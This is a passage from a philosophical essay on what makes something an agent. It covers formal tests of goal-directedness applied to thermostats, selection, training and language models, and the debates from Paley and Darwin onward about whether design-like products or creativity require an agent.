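The word "probably" allows for cases like Block's machine, which we can usually exclude by considering how much the system would have to store or by examining how it works. An interpretationist might say that the first two conditions are enough for agency. Searle could accept both and still insist that the system has only as-if goals.

A planner can meet these conditions in a way that natural selection does not. Suppose we ask a language-model agent to fix a bug in a program but mislead it about which file the bug is in. We can predict that it will search the wrong file, find nothing there and then look elsewhere. We make this prediction by combining a fixed goal with a changing belief, and we could use the same method for a task involving a train timetable or a legal contract. A simple rule such as the thermostat's would not cover all these cases.

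We can predict the course of natural selection from facts about which organisms reproduce, and that of gradient descent from the formula for its next step. Treating either process as an agent doesn't improve these predictions. The argument can therefore support the agency of some trained systems and many animals without supporting the agency of the processes that produced them. Borderline cases are harder because we would need to say how to measure the simplicity of a description and how much better its predictions have to be.

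## Formal tests for agency

To settle borderline cases, we need to measure how much it helps to describe something as an agent. AI researchers have proposed several calculations for this, most inspired by Dennett's intentional stance. The calculations compare the agent with different alternatives, so they can disagree about the same system.

### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from a record of what a system observed and did, and compare two explanations of it. If the system is a device, a rule turns its inputs directly into outputs. If it is an agent, it has a goal and usually picks the actions that best achieve it. The two explanations start out equally probable, so Bayes' rule gives:

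probability of an agent = *A* ÷ (*A* + *D*)

Here *A* is the probability that an agent would produce this behaviour, and *D* is the probability that a device would.

Orseau and his co-authors tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends only on what is in front of it and which way it last moved. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons but sometimes makes mistakes. The calculation averages over all possible rules for a device, and over all possible goals and error rates for an agent.

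Suppose the triangle takes ten steps straight towards the red balloon and away from the other three, with an empty cell ahead of it each time. Averaged over every rate of error, an agent that wants the red balloon would do this with probability 1/11. Red is only one of four possible goals, so *A* is about 1/44. A device would have to make the same move ten times in the same situation, and the probability of this, averaged over all rules, is *D* = 1/286. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 87 per cent.

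The published experiments used longer and more varied paths. Their results imply these odds:

| Path | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | About 12 to 1 |

An agent can be inefficient and still pass the test, because a device would be unlikely to reach a distant balloon at all. A weakness of the test is that it must classify the random path as either an agent's or a device's, even though both explanations predict that path worse than guessing does.

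The result also depends on which agents and devices we consider. On one path, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. A device explained this better than an agent with a single goal did, but an agent that could change its goal explained it much better than either.

A deeper problem arises if a device can be any computer program. A device can then contain a planner, so we can redescribe every agent as a device whose program is longer by a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. But they warn that everything may then look like an agent, because the agent explanation is not penalised for the time its planning takes. To compensate, they propose a further penalty on goals.

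They discuss two more familiar systems without doing the calculation. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near the chosen temperature". The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, picks moves without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of weights, but describing it as an agent that wants to win is easy.

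### Measuring goal-directedness against chance

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better a goal predicts a system's behaviour than chance does. Their calculation takes a policy, a way to find out what its actions lead to, and a utility function *U* that represents the possible goal. The score is zero for random behaviour and increases the better the goal predicts what the system does.

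To turn a goal into a prediction, they assume that an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to

*e*^(*β* × expected *U* of the action)

The number *β* represents how reliably the agent pursues the goal. At zero it chooses at random, and at high values it almost always chooses the best action. The calculation uses whichever *β* predicts the behaviour best. For a single decision, the score is then:

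average log of the probability predicted for the action taken − log(1 ÷ number of options)

For several decisions, we add up the scores.

Their example is a mouse that can smell whether some cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best prediction also gives a probability of 0.8 to going towards the cheese, so the average log probability is

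0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

Guessing gives log ½, or −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because the score measures how unlikely the result is to have been an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

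They also tested the measure on a small grid in which wind can blow the agent towards a cliff. An optimal policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square but 16.8 when it was any of three squares, since success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent is trying. With four squares the score rose slightly, to 18.9.

When the goal was unknown, a small neural network was trained to find the utility function that best fitted the policy. The scores stayed between about 32 and 35 regardless of how many squares counted as the goal. The policy always went for the nearest goal squares, so it looked like the policy of an agent whose only goal was to reach them.

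A comparison with chance tests whether a goal predicts behaviour well, but not whether a simple rule without goals would do worse. The comparison with devices tests both. In the comparison with chance, a thermostat that always switches the heating in whichever direction brings the room closer to 20 degrees scores the maximum of 0.69 per decision, even though its two switching rules predict the same behaviour.

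In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object that the measure fails when a system cannot affect its goal. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse that wants cheese and one that is just wandering may behave the same way. MacDermott and colleagues prove that both would score zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every mouse is as goal-directed as it could be. But a score of zero is reasonable for a measure of evidence, because nothing a mouse does in that maze could reveal whether it wants cheese.

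The choice of variables is a more serious difficulty, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. Any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if its "goal" can be to perform exactly those actions. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore mean little, so we have to measure the model's effects on something else.

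### Whether a system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as anything designed to do so, but it is not an agent by this definition because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

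In their example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7, and going left with a probability of 0.3. If we move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the mouse should start going left once it has had time to learn this. It should also switch if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

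The causal structure has two levels. On the lower level, the mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. The upper level contains the mechanisms behind these three variables: the mouse's decision rule, how slippery the ice is, and where the cheese usually is. If the mouse is an agent, the other two mechanisms both affect its decision rule.

The test takes the results of experiments on such a system and works roughly as follows:

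1. Change one variable or mechanism at a time, hold the others fixed, and draw an arrow to whatever responds.
2. Cut off the choice from its effects. If the decision rule stops responding to the other mechanisms, the system was adapting because of those effects.
3. Cut off each possible goal from its own effects. If the decision rule still responds to changes in how that goal comes about, the system values it for its own sake.

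In the third step, a mouse whose position no longer affects its chance of getting cheese will ignore the ice, because its position was only a means to the cheese. The output is a diagram showing which variables are decisions, which are goals, and which of them belong to the same agent.

The second step keeps the definition from being too broad. A river changes course if the land changes, but where it divides, more of the water takes the steeper channel whether or not that channel leads to the sea. The river fails this step because it responds to the slope and not to where the water ends up.

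Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies agents correctly if, among other assumptions, every agent always makes the best choice for its goals and only decisions adapt in this way. The proof therefore shows that the method correctly applies their definition, not that the definition is right. The method also wrongly counts a person and a robot as one agent when they share a goal.

Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether we include the process that created it. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold. It does not adapt to the change, so it is not an agent on its own. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. Similarly, they count reinforcement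 learning training as an agent but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy stops adapting once its weights are fixed.

They think the system being tested often needs to include the process that created it, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from that process. This makes sense for training, where the algorithm adapts the policy without anyone deciding what the new policy should be. It is less convincing for the thermostat, because the designers do all the adapting. By the same reasoning, a hammer together with its makers would be an agent, but only because the makers are agents.

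### Applying the tests to selection and training

None of these papers tests a population under selection, but the prisoner's dilemma can illustrate such a test. Suppose we record only whether the share of cooperators rose or fell in each of eight generations, and it fell every time. If we treat average fitness as the goal, the comparison with devices gives this record a probability of 1/9 under either explanation, since the possible agents include one that always makes the wrong choice. The probability that the population is an agent is therefore exactly one half. If we record the exact shares instead, the replicator equation predicts all of them and the goal of higher fitness predicts none, so the comparison strongly favors the device.

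This illustrates Kenton and colleagues' objection that the comparison can measure little when a system has very few possible behaviours, because every description of its policy is already short.

With average fitness as the goal, the population gets the maximum score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, 0.69 per generation, because it lowers its fitness as reliably as something trying to lower it would. With their optional minus sign, the score is −0.69.

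A lineage can pass the causal test if we allow it enough generations. Suppose forest replaces open country, and short-legged wolves now catch more prey than long-legged ones. Short legs will spread because of their effect on reproduction. Within a single generation, the lineage fails the test because no wolf's legs change. Even when it passes, the only goal the test identifies is to spread whichever type reproduces most, which is uninformative.

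The score can depend heavily on which options we compare. When gradient descent's steps were too large, the weight moved from 2 to 5.6 and the squared error grew from 9 to 61. Moving the same distance down would have raised the error to 190. If up and down are the only options, the algorithm took the better one and gets the maximum score of 0.69 for pursuing low error. If it could also have stayed at 2, staying would have been best, and the same move scores only 0.06 out of a possible 1.10.

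In the table, an asterisk marks a verdict or result from the paper that proposed the test. The others are illustrations.

| | Agent or device? | Goal-directedness score | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Borderline* | High | No alone, yes with its designers* |
| Population under selection | Device, if we record exact shares | High for lowering fitness, in a prisoner's dilemma | Yes over many generations, no within one |
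| Training process | Device, because a formula gives each step | High or low, depending on the options | Yes, for reinforcement learning* |
| Frozen trained system | Agent, for AlphaGo's policy network* | High for a skilled fixed policy* | Usually no* |

The tests differ most clearly on the frozen system. AlphaGo's policy network behaves as though its goal were to win, which is enough to make it an agent under Orseau and colleagues' test. But if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the frozen network would keep playing for more territory. Kenton and colleagues would therefore not count it as an agent on its own.

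### Boundaries and timescales

In the game with the coin and the chest, the result of the causal test depends on how many games we watch. After the chest turned out to be empty, the model-free player needed several more games to switch to the coin, so it fails the test over one game but passes it over ten. If an engineer switches off its learning, the player fails over any number of games, although its next move is the same either way. Under Butlin's account, the player would still be an agent with its learning switched off.

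Choices like these make up the reference frame, and Abel and colleagues argue that agency depends on it. They consider four properties of an agent in turn.

**Individuality.** An agent needs a boundary, but we can often draw it in several places. For a neural network that plays a game, the boundary could include every layer and the source of its random numbers, or only the last few layers. Abel and colleagues anticipate the objection that choosing a boundary only settles which thing we are asking about, and say that their argument does not depend on individuality alone.

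**Source of action.** An agent must cause its own actions, and whether a causal model shows this depends on which variables we include. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about their own test. If the model omits a real goal, the test will label whatever leads to that goal as the goal.

This might show only that some models are incomplete. If a scientist moves a rat's paw, the movement isn't the rat's own, even if the model leaves the scientist out. But two accurate models can also disagree, because the number of agents depends on the level of detail. Some reinforcement learning systems have an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts how much reward each will bring. In a detailed model of such a system, Kenton and colleagues find two agents, because the actor's goal is to choose the actions the critic rates highly and the critic's goal is to predict reward accurately.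 In a coarser model, they find only one agent, whose goal is reward.

**Normativity.** An agent must have a goal, but we can ascribe some goal to anything that produces an output. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Any behaviour is also consistent with a reward that is always zero, because every action is then equally good. To rule out such goals, we need a further principle, for example that the goal should be simple or useful for prediction.

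Rajcic and Søgaard add that goals can differ in endless small ways. A mouse might want cheese in general, this particular piece, or anything that will satisfy its hunger. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. But we could replace the cheese with bread and see whether the mouse still comes. Experiments can't distinguish between all possible goals, but they can rule many out, just as measurements can rule out scientific theories without leaving only one.

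Abel and colleagues go too far in calling the choice of principle arbitrary, since we have good reasons to prefer simple explanations in every other science. Someone who accepts the autonomy account would also say that a bacterium in poison is failing no matter what goal an observer ascribes to it.

**Adaptivity.** An agent must adapt to its circumstances, but whether a system adapts depends on which changes count. A thermostat changes its output when the room gets cold but always follows the same rule, so it adapts only if changing its output is enough. Disagreement over whether it adapts seems to be about the meaning of the word, since changing an output and changing a rule are different abilities.

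Much of what looks like frame-dependence may be ambiguity of this kind. Physicists have an exact rule for converting a speed from one frame to another, but Abel and colleagues say they have not yet mathematically defined a frame for agency or formally proved their claim. Until someone does, the argument is best taken as a reason to state what we are including, over what period, and compared with what.

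### Tests on language models

A language model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it isn't pursuing the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a 2025 method by the AI researcher Tom Everitt and colleagues that tries to separate the two. It measures a model's abilities, works out the best result that a model with those abilities could achieve, and compares this with what the model does. For example, a model that can do each of a task's three steps 90 per cent of the time should finish the task about 73 per cent of the time. If it finishes only 40 per cent of the time, lack of ability at the separate steps does not explain the shortfall.

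*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also begins with tests of ability. It then tests whether the model's behaviour still follows the goals when its surroundings change or a task has several goals. Finally, it uses probes, small programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity, to look for information about the goal before and after the model reasons.

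Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals are stored where a probe could find them. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This result is a good reason not to expect to read a goal directly from the weights, since very different weights can produce the same behaviour. It is weaker evidence against probes that measure a network's activity during a task.

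Language models also make it harder to say whether a frozen system is an agent. Kenton and colleagues said that most reinforcement learning agents would need retraining before they pursued a different policy. But suppose a language-model agent with frozen weights reads a notice that the command for saving a file now deletes it. If it switches to another command in order to save the file, it has adapted to a change in what its actions do. It would then pass the causal test for changes it can read about, even if we don't count its training as part of the agent.

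## What design-like products show about their source

The tests for agency require a record of what a system does, or a chance to change its surroundings and see how it responds. Often we have only the product. Someone who digs up a stone axe can tell that it had a maker without ever meeting them. A wing or a clever move at Go might seem to support the same conclusion.

### Paley's watch

In *Natural Theology* (1802), the clergyman William Paley imagined finding a watch on a heath. He thought a stone might have lain there forever, but the watch must have had a maker, because its parts are "put together for a purpose". He argued that the eye is as much proof of a maker as the telescope is.

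Readers usually take Paley's argument as an analogy, that eyes resemble watches and watches have makers, so eyes probably have one too. The philosopher David Hume had already objected to such arguments that living things are not very like machines, and that the evidence fits an amateur designer or a committee as well as it fits God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Arguments for God's Existence* instead reads Paley as treating the watch and the eye as two examples of one rule, that an arrangement of parts for a purpose shows that a mind produced it. On this reading, the argument depends less on how closely eyes resemble watches than on whether anything without a mind can produce such an arrangement.

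*Darwin's Causal Argument Against Creationism* (Clatterbuck, 2022) presents Paley's reasoning as a comparison of two hypotheses, chance and design. An eye has a function, and most ways of rearranging its parts would stop it working. Chance collisions of matter would almost never produce an eye, but a designer who wanted an animal to see might well make one. If these are the only options, the eye is strong evidence of a designer.

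Paley considered a watch that could make other watches, and thought it would only increase our admiration for whoever built the first. He did not consider that the copies might vary and that some might leave more copies than others, a possibility that would have given him a third option besides chance and design.

### Darwin's two arguments against design

Darwin supplied the third option, but he also had to show that it explained organisms better than design did. In the *Origin* he argued from imperfections. Upland geese have webbed feet although they rarely go near water, and some beetles have shrivelled wings under wing-cases that do not open. Inheritance from ancestors that swam or flew would explain these traits. The long detour of the giraffe's laryngeal nerve is a later example.

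This argument depends on guessing what a designer would want. Some of Darwin's opponents said God made the peacock's tail for its beauty. If a believer in design can always think of another motive, no trait can count against design. Clatterbuck points out that Darwin sometimes treated imperfections as evidence against a designer and sometimes suggested there could be no such evidence. Darwin told Asa Gray in November 1860 that he was "in a hopeless muddle".

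Darwin's later argument does not depend on motives. Gray had suggested that God leads variation "along certain beneficial lines", so that selection works on material God has prepared. Darwin answered that pigeon breeders could produce short or long beaks from the same stock, as they chose. If God had led the variations towards one result, breeding should have worked much better in that direction.

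Biologists now express the idea as an equation:

probability of a mutation if it would help = probability of the same mutation if it would not

Suppose bacteria can turn green or red by mutation, and each colour hides them on a matching background. If green mutations occur in one birth in a million on both green and red backgrounds, their rate doesn't depend on whether they are useful. Red mutations could be ten times rarer and still be independent of usefulness, as long as they were equally common on both backgrounds.

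Clatterbuck adds a step that Darwin left out. Things with a common cause are normally correlated, as ice cream sales and murders might be if hot weather increased both. Variation and selection are not correlated in this way, so they probably have no common cause, such as a designer who planned the results of evolution. Near the end of his life, Darwin wrote that he saw "no more design" in variation and selection "than in the course which the wind blows".

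The missing correlation does not prove that there is no causal link, because two effects can cancel out. A contraceptive pill may cause blood clots but also prevent pregnancy, which causes clots too, so women who take it may have no more clots than women who do not. God could also have caused a few particular mutations without disturbing the overall statistics, just as someone could fix one toss in a long series without making the coin look unfair. Clatterbuck accepts both possibilities and concludes only that the argument makes design less likely, because a designer who already knew the solution would not need largely random means.

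Even if variations arise independently of what anyone wants, an agent could still be selecting among them. A breeder who wants a fantail pigeon and gets one has produced it on purpose, although the variations arose independently of that aim. To rule out such an agent in the wild, we need the earlier point that ordinary causes of birth and death determine which animals breed there.

### Whether selection is the only natural source of good design

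Many philosophers and biologists think that Darwin explained the same good design that Paley did, and that selection is the only natural process that can explain it. They therefore treat a well-designed trait as evidence of selection, just as Paley treated it as evidence of God. The philosopher Tim Lewens describes this view in *The Problems of Biological Design* (2010) and sees three problems in it, which he calls continuity, monopoly and inference.

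The problem of continuity is whether Paley and modern biologists are explaining the same thing. Both tried to explain eyes and wings, but Paley wanted to explain the work of a benevolent creator, and selection also produces wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive.

The claim that only selection produces design-like features is hard to defend if it covers every feature that suits its owner. The bones in a tennis player's hitting arm thicken without any selection among tennis players. Gradient descent also fits a network's weights to a task without any competing candidates. But something had to set up both of these fitting processes, and for bone it was probably selection. The claim is more plausible if it covers only how complex adaptations first arise where no such process exists.

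This makes good design weaker evidence of selection. The thickened bone is good evidence that selection favoured an ability to respond to strain, but not that it favoured thick bones in the right arm.

Selection can also occur where nobody finds it useful to talk about design. Wouters's review of Lewens's book *Organisms and Artifacts* describes Lewens's example of clay crystals, which undergo selection although no one speaks of their functions. Conversely, chemists who test millions of random molecules may find it helpful to talk about the function of one that works as a drug, even though the molecules did not evolve by selection. Lewens concludes that talk of function is useful because of a thing's internal structure. Wouters asks why Lewens then still defines function by the process that produced the thing.

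### Purposes with and without a purposer

One reason to define function by a process is that doing so explains how a trait can have a purpose that nobody gave it. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued that hearts plainly have a purpose, that only an account with a designer can explain this, and that this gives us a powerful argument for God. Graham replies in *Intelligent Design and Selective History* that purposes have two sources.

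The familiar source of design-like products is deliberate design. A watch is for telling the time because its maker wanted it to do that. It may also tick and leave a mark on the wrist, but these are side effects.

The other source is a history of selection. On Graham's account, a thing has the function of producing some effect if:

1. it is a copy of earlier things of the same type;
2. those earlier things produced the effect;
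3. there was selection for the type because they produced it.

Birds can easily see brown beetles on green leaves, so green beetles survive more often and leave more offspring, until nearly all the beetles are green. The green colour then has the function of hiding the beetle.

None of the three conditions requires an intention, so a purpose of this kind gives us no reason to infer that someone intended it. The definition still captures much of what we mean by "purpose", because it separates purposes from side effects and allows a thing to fail at its purpose.

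The two sources can also combine in one object. A manufacturer may invent a belt buckle for its looks but keep copying it because it holds trousers up. Holding trousers up is then a function the buckle got from selection, regardless of what its inventor intended.

The Evolving Thoughts blog post *Does teleology hang on in Venice* allows talk of purpose only where a purposive system intended something, and denies that selection is such a system. This is partly a dispute about a word, because anyone who reserves "purpose" for intentions can still speak of the effects for which a trait was selected. Neither definition helps Plantinga. If purposes can come from selection, the heart's purpose doesn't require a designer, and if they require an intention by definition, we cannot know that the heart has a purpose until we know that someone intended it.

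### Author or sieve

An alternative to a designer as an explanation should account for where new things come from, and early critics doubted that natural selection could. In 1860 the geologist Charles Lyell compared selection to the Hindu gods Vishnu, who preserves, and Shiva, who destroys, but wrote that the creative power, represented by Brahma, must be something else.

Darwin replied in 1868 by comparing selection to an architect who has to build with stones that have fallen from a cliff. Natural laws determined the shape of each stone, but those laws had nothing to do with the building. If the architect finds wedge-shaped stones for the arches and long ones for the lintels, we admire the architect, not the stones. Darwin thought selection deserved the credit for the same reason.

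Beatty (2016), in *The Creativity of Natural Selection?*, notes that the architect begins the work in this comparison, since the stones may have lain there for thousands of years before the architect arrives. Darwin similarly imagined wolves that already differed in speed, but whose population began to change only when deer became scarce. In another of his examples, change began when a wolf was born with a new taste in prey. He removed this example in 1869, after the engineer Fleeming Jenkin found a flaw in it. Darwin believed that offspring are a blend of their parents, so a single unusual wolf's pups would inherit half of its difference, their pups a quarter, and the fifth generation only a thirty-second. Selection therefore had to work on variation that many wolves already shared.

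On Beatty's account, people who called selection creative meant that it starts evolutionary change and is responsible for some of the variation it acts on. Wallace and the biologist August Weismann used breeding to defend the second claim, which sounds odd if variation is independent of selection. If a breeder keeps only the birds with the longest tail feathers, the next generation varies around a longer average, and some of its feathers are longer than any before. Japanese breeders had obtained cocks with feathers six feet long, though no such bird had suddenly appeared in an ordinary flock.

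The botanist Hugo de Vries and the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan denied that this could continue indefinitely. They pointed to experiments in which selection soon used up the variation and progress stopped until a new mutation occurred. De Vries called selection a sieve that "creates nothing", and Morgan described the origin of new types as "the real creative steps". The geneticist William Castle seemed to have evidence against them when he bred rats with a black hood until some were entirely black and others entirely white. He first thought selection had modified the gene for the hood, but later conceded that it had probably sorted the existing versions of several genes.

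An example with invented numbers shows how much both sides got right. Suppose feather length depends on ten genes, a tenth of birds have the "long" version of each, and a bird inherits each gene independently of the others. A bird then has a one in ten billion chance of having all ten long versions, so there has probably never been one. If selection makes each long version nine times as common, the chance rises to about 35 per cent. Selection has then produced a new kind of bird without any new mutation, as Wallace and Weismann expected. But once every bird has all ten long versions, feathers can't get any longer until a mutation occurs, as Morgan expected.

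In *The Causal Structure of Natural Selection*, Pence (2023) suggests that the Darwinians thought selection moved a population through a fixed range of possible combinations, while Morgan and de Vries thought mutation added new possibilities. The bacteria in Barnett's experiment don't fit neatly into either view, because selection among lineages made one type of mutation much more frequent.

### Two mutations

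Selection also affects what later mutations can produce. Suppose a useful trait requires two mutations, each occurring independently in one birth in a million. Both occur together in only one birth in a trillion. But if the first is useful by itself and spreads until every individual has it, any birth with the second will have the trait, which takes only about a million more births.

This simple comparison leaves out several things:

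- **Bad luck:** a useful mutation can disappear before it spreads. If carriers leave 10 per cent more offspring than others, and the number of offspring varies at random in a standard way, each new mutant has about an 18 per cent chance of founding a lasting line. One that succeeds appears about once in 5.7 million births.
- **Time to spread:** in an asexual population of a million, the descendants of one mutant take about 290 generations to replace everyone else, which means about 290 million births.
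- **Other routes:** the two mutations need not occur in the same birth, even if the first is harmful, as when bacteria crossed a fitness valley. The table uses the numbers from that earlier example.

| How the pair arises | Births needed, on average |
|---|---|
| Both mutations in one birth | 1 trillion |
| The first is harmful, and a carrier mutates again | About 50 billion |
| The first is useful and spreads before the second occurs | About 300 million |

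The last figure is probably too high, because the second mutation can occur while the first is still spreading. The advantage of acquiring mutations one at a time grows with the number of mutations. Ten such mutations would occur together once in 10⁶⁰ births, but if each were useful as soon as it appeared, they could follow one another in about three billion births.

Selection is more than a filter because it acts on things that reproduce, so it affects what it will later select from. The second mutation still occurs in one birth in a million, but by spreading the first mutation, selection increases the number of births in which the second would complete the pair. This works quickly only if the first mutation is useful on its own, and nothing in the process favours that mutation because of the pair it will eventually help to form.

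### What Neander and Sober disagreed about

Sober and the philosopher Karen Neander debated at length how much of such a result selection explains. In 1984 Sober argued that selection explains why a population consists of organisms with a certain trait, but not why any one of them has it. The earlier example of choir auditions illustrates the same point.

Neander objected in 1988 that this overlooks what happens when selection acts repeatedly. When selection makes one mutation common, a second is more likely to occur in an organism that already has the first. Selection therefore helps explain why organisms with both mutations exist at all, as well as why they later become common. Sober replied in 1995, defending his claim about individuals, and Neander responded the same year.

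Philosophers call Sober's position the Negative View. *No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions* states it as the claim that selection never explains why an organism has a trait rather than lacking it. For example, a single bacterium with both mutations inherited the first from its parent and got the second through a copying error, and selection was not involved in either event. But Birch notes in *The Negative View of Natural Selection* (2012) that this view still allows selection to explain why a new type of trait arises in a population, which is much of what Neander wanted.

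The remaining dispute is about whether selection explains why an individual has its traits. Defenders of the Negative View ask whether a particular bacterium would have lacked the trait if there had been no selection. Without selection, its parent would probably never have existed. On one view of identity, the bacterium could not have had a different parent, so it would not have existed either, with or without the trait. Birch argues that this is the wrong test of explanation. He also finds it surprising that the scope of selection should depend on whether an individual could have had a different origin. The question remains open, and *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation* (Witteveen 2019) defends the Negative View.

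The outcome matters less for the comparison with an author. Novelists get credit for the existence of a novel with a certain plot, not for explaining why one printed copy contains that plot rather than another. Selection deserves some credit of this kind for the pair of mutations. But an earthquake can also explain why a new lake exists, so deserving such credit is not enough to make selection an agent.

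### The target in the weasel program

Richard Dawkins illustrated the power of repeated selection with a computer program in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). The program's target is a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel", which has 28 characters including spaces. Random typing on 27 keys would produce the line about once in 10⁴⁰ attempts.

The program starts with a random string of 28 characters. It makes many copies with occasional errors, keeps the copy closest to the line from *Hamlet*, and copies that one in turn. In the three runs Dawkins reported, it reached the line in 43, 64 and 41 generations.

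The program was so fast because Dawkins had stored the line in it. A string with 14 correct characters is as meaningless as a string with 13, but the program keeps the one with 14 because it compares both with the stored line. If it had kept only strings that made sense, it would have had nothing to select for a very long time. Dawkins admitted that the program was misleading in this respect, because evolution has no distant target. The program does show that small steps can add up quickly if each one is an improvement. In living things, each step has to be an improvement in its own right, like the first of the two mutations.

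Programmers do not always supply this much. An engineer might evolve a radio antenna by having a program vary its shape and keep whichever versions receive the strongest signal. The engineer supplies only the test and may be surprised by the shape that wins. The antenna still shows that an agent was involved, because someone wanted a strong signal and made the program select for it. When a simulation produces something that looks designed, we should therefore check who wrote the test and how much of the answer it already contained.

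In *Can Evolved Biological Teleology Provide Evidence of Design?*, Kojonen (2022) instead uses evolutionary algorithms to argue for design. If a designed process can produce antennas, perhaps God designed evolution to produce eyes. Kojonen also argues that the products of an automated factory are evidence that someone designed the factory. Gray had similarly argued that a watchmaker who builds a machine to make watches has still designed the watches.

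These examples show that a designer can work through an indirect process. But we infer a designer from a factory's products partly because we know that people build factories. We have no such knowledge about the origin of natural selection, which needs only things that reproduce with heritable differences. Kojonen also discusses arguments that the laws of nature that make evolution possible are themselves designed. Those arguments need separate evidence about the laws, and the apparent design of an eye adds little support.

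### From "designed-looking" to "made by an agent"

A product supports the conclusion that an agent made it only if an agent would have been more likely than the alternatives to produce it. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds:

new odds of an agent = old odds × probability of the product if an agent made it ÷ probability if something else did

When chance is the only alternative to an agent, the probability of getting an eye without an agent is tiny, so the eye makes an agent overwhelmingly likely. But if an agent and unguided selection would each produce an eye this good half the time, the ratio of the two probabilities is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, and the quality of the eye does not change the odds.

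Other features can still shift the odds. Suppose selection would leave a detour like the one in the giraffe's nerve half the time, but a designer free to start again would leave one only one time in a hundred. Finding the detour then multiplies the odds of selection over that designer by fifty. It doesn't change the odds of selection over a designer who had to modify existing animals and would leave the detour just as often.

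Paley was right to infer that a watch has a designer. Watches don't reproduce, so the kind of selection that produced eyes cannot explain them, and we know that watchmakers exist. The stone axe is a similar case.

A strong move at Go is harder to interpret. Engineers chose the measure of success used to train the network, so agents were involved, but none of them chose the move. The network may have searched ahead and evaluated the positions the move would lead to, or it may have made the move because training had strengthened similar responses in similar positions. Either process could produce the same move, so we cannot tell from its quality which one did. To find out, we would have to look inside the network or change the rules and see what it plays.

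## Whether creativity requires an agent

When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, commentators credited it with the kind of creativity that people associate with artistic genius, as Pearson, Dennis and Cheong note in *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026). People also call evolution creative when they look at its products. Many philosophers reject both descriptions because they think creativity requires an agent who intends to make something.

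Currie and Turner (2023), in *Creativity Without Agency*, set out the argument against evolution in order to attack it:

1. A special value attaches to the products of creative processes.
2. Only intentional processes can be creative.
3. Evolution is not intentional.
4. Therefore evolution is not creative, and whatever value its products have is not creative value.

Someone who thinks that God guides evolution could deny the third premise. Currie and Turner accept it and deny the second.

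### Gaut's painter and his oyster

Psychologists usually define a creative product as one that is new and valuable. Paul and Stokes point out in *Attributing Creativity* that this definition suits experiments, because a researcher can check whether an answer solves a set problem and whether the subject has given it before. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes what is new in history from what is new to the person, so a child who works out a well-known theorem alone can still be creative.

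In *Creativity and imagination*, the philosopher Berys Gaut (2003) thinks that newness and value are not enough for creativity. He imagines that someone daubs him with paint and locks him in a dark room with a blank canvas. He thrashes about for hours trying to get out and unknowingly covers the canvas with a superb and original abstract painting. Gaut says he has not painted creatively, because he made the picture by chance. He also denies that someone is creative if they find a valuable result by mechanically trying every possibility. He uses "flair" for whatever a maker needs to rule out at least these two cases.

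Paul and Stokes find four requirements in Gaut's account of flair:

- **Purpose:** the maker is trying to do something.
- **Understanding:** the maker knows the field and does not just apply its rules by rote.
- **Judgement:** the maker can tell, for example, when a rule is appropriate.
- **Evaluation:** the maker assesses the work along the way and knows when to continue, change course or stop.

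Currie and Turner's example is the Swiss engineer Georges de Mestral, who noticed in 1941 how burrs clung to his trousers and his dog. He set out to make a synthetic burr, using what he knew about materials. He replaced cotton with nylon because cotton wore out, and kept working for about eight years until he had Velcro.

In 2018 Gaut added three examples from nature: an oyster that produces a new pearl, a tree that produces an elegant canopy of leaves, and movements of the Earth's crust that produce unique diamonds. If creativity were only a disposition to make new and valuable things, all three would be creative. Gaut says none of them is, because none is an agent and we praise only agents and their products.

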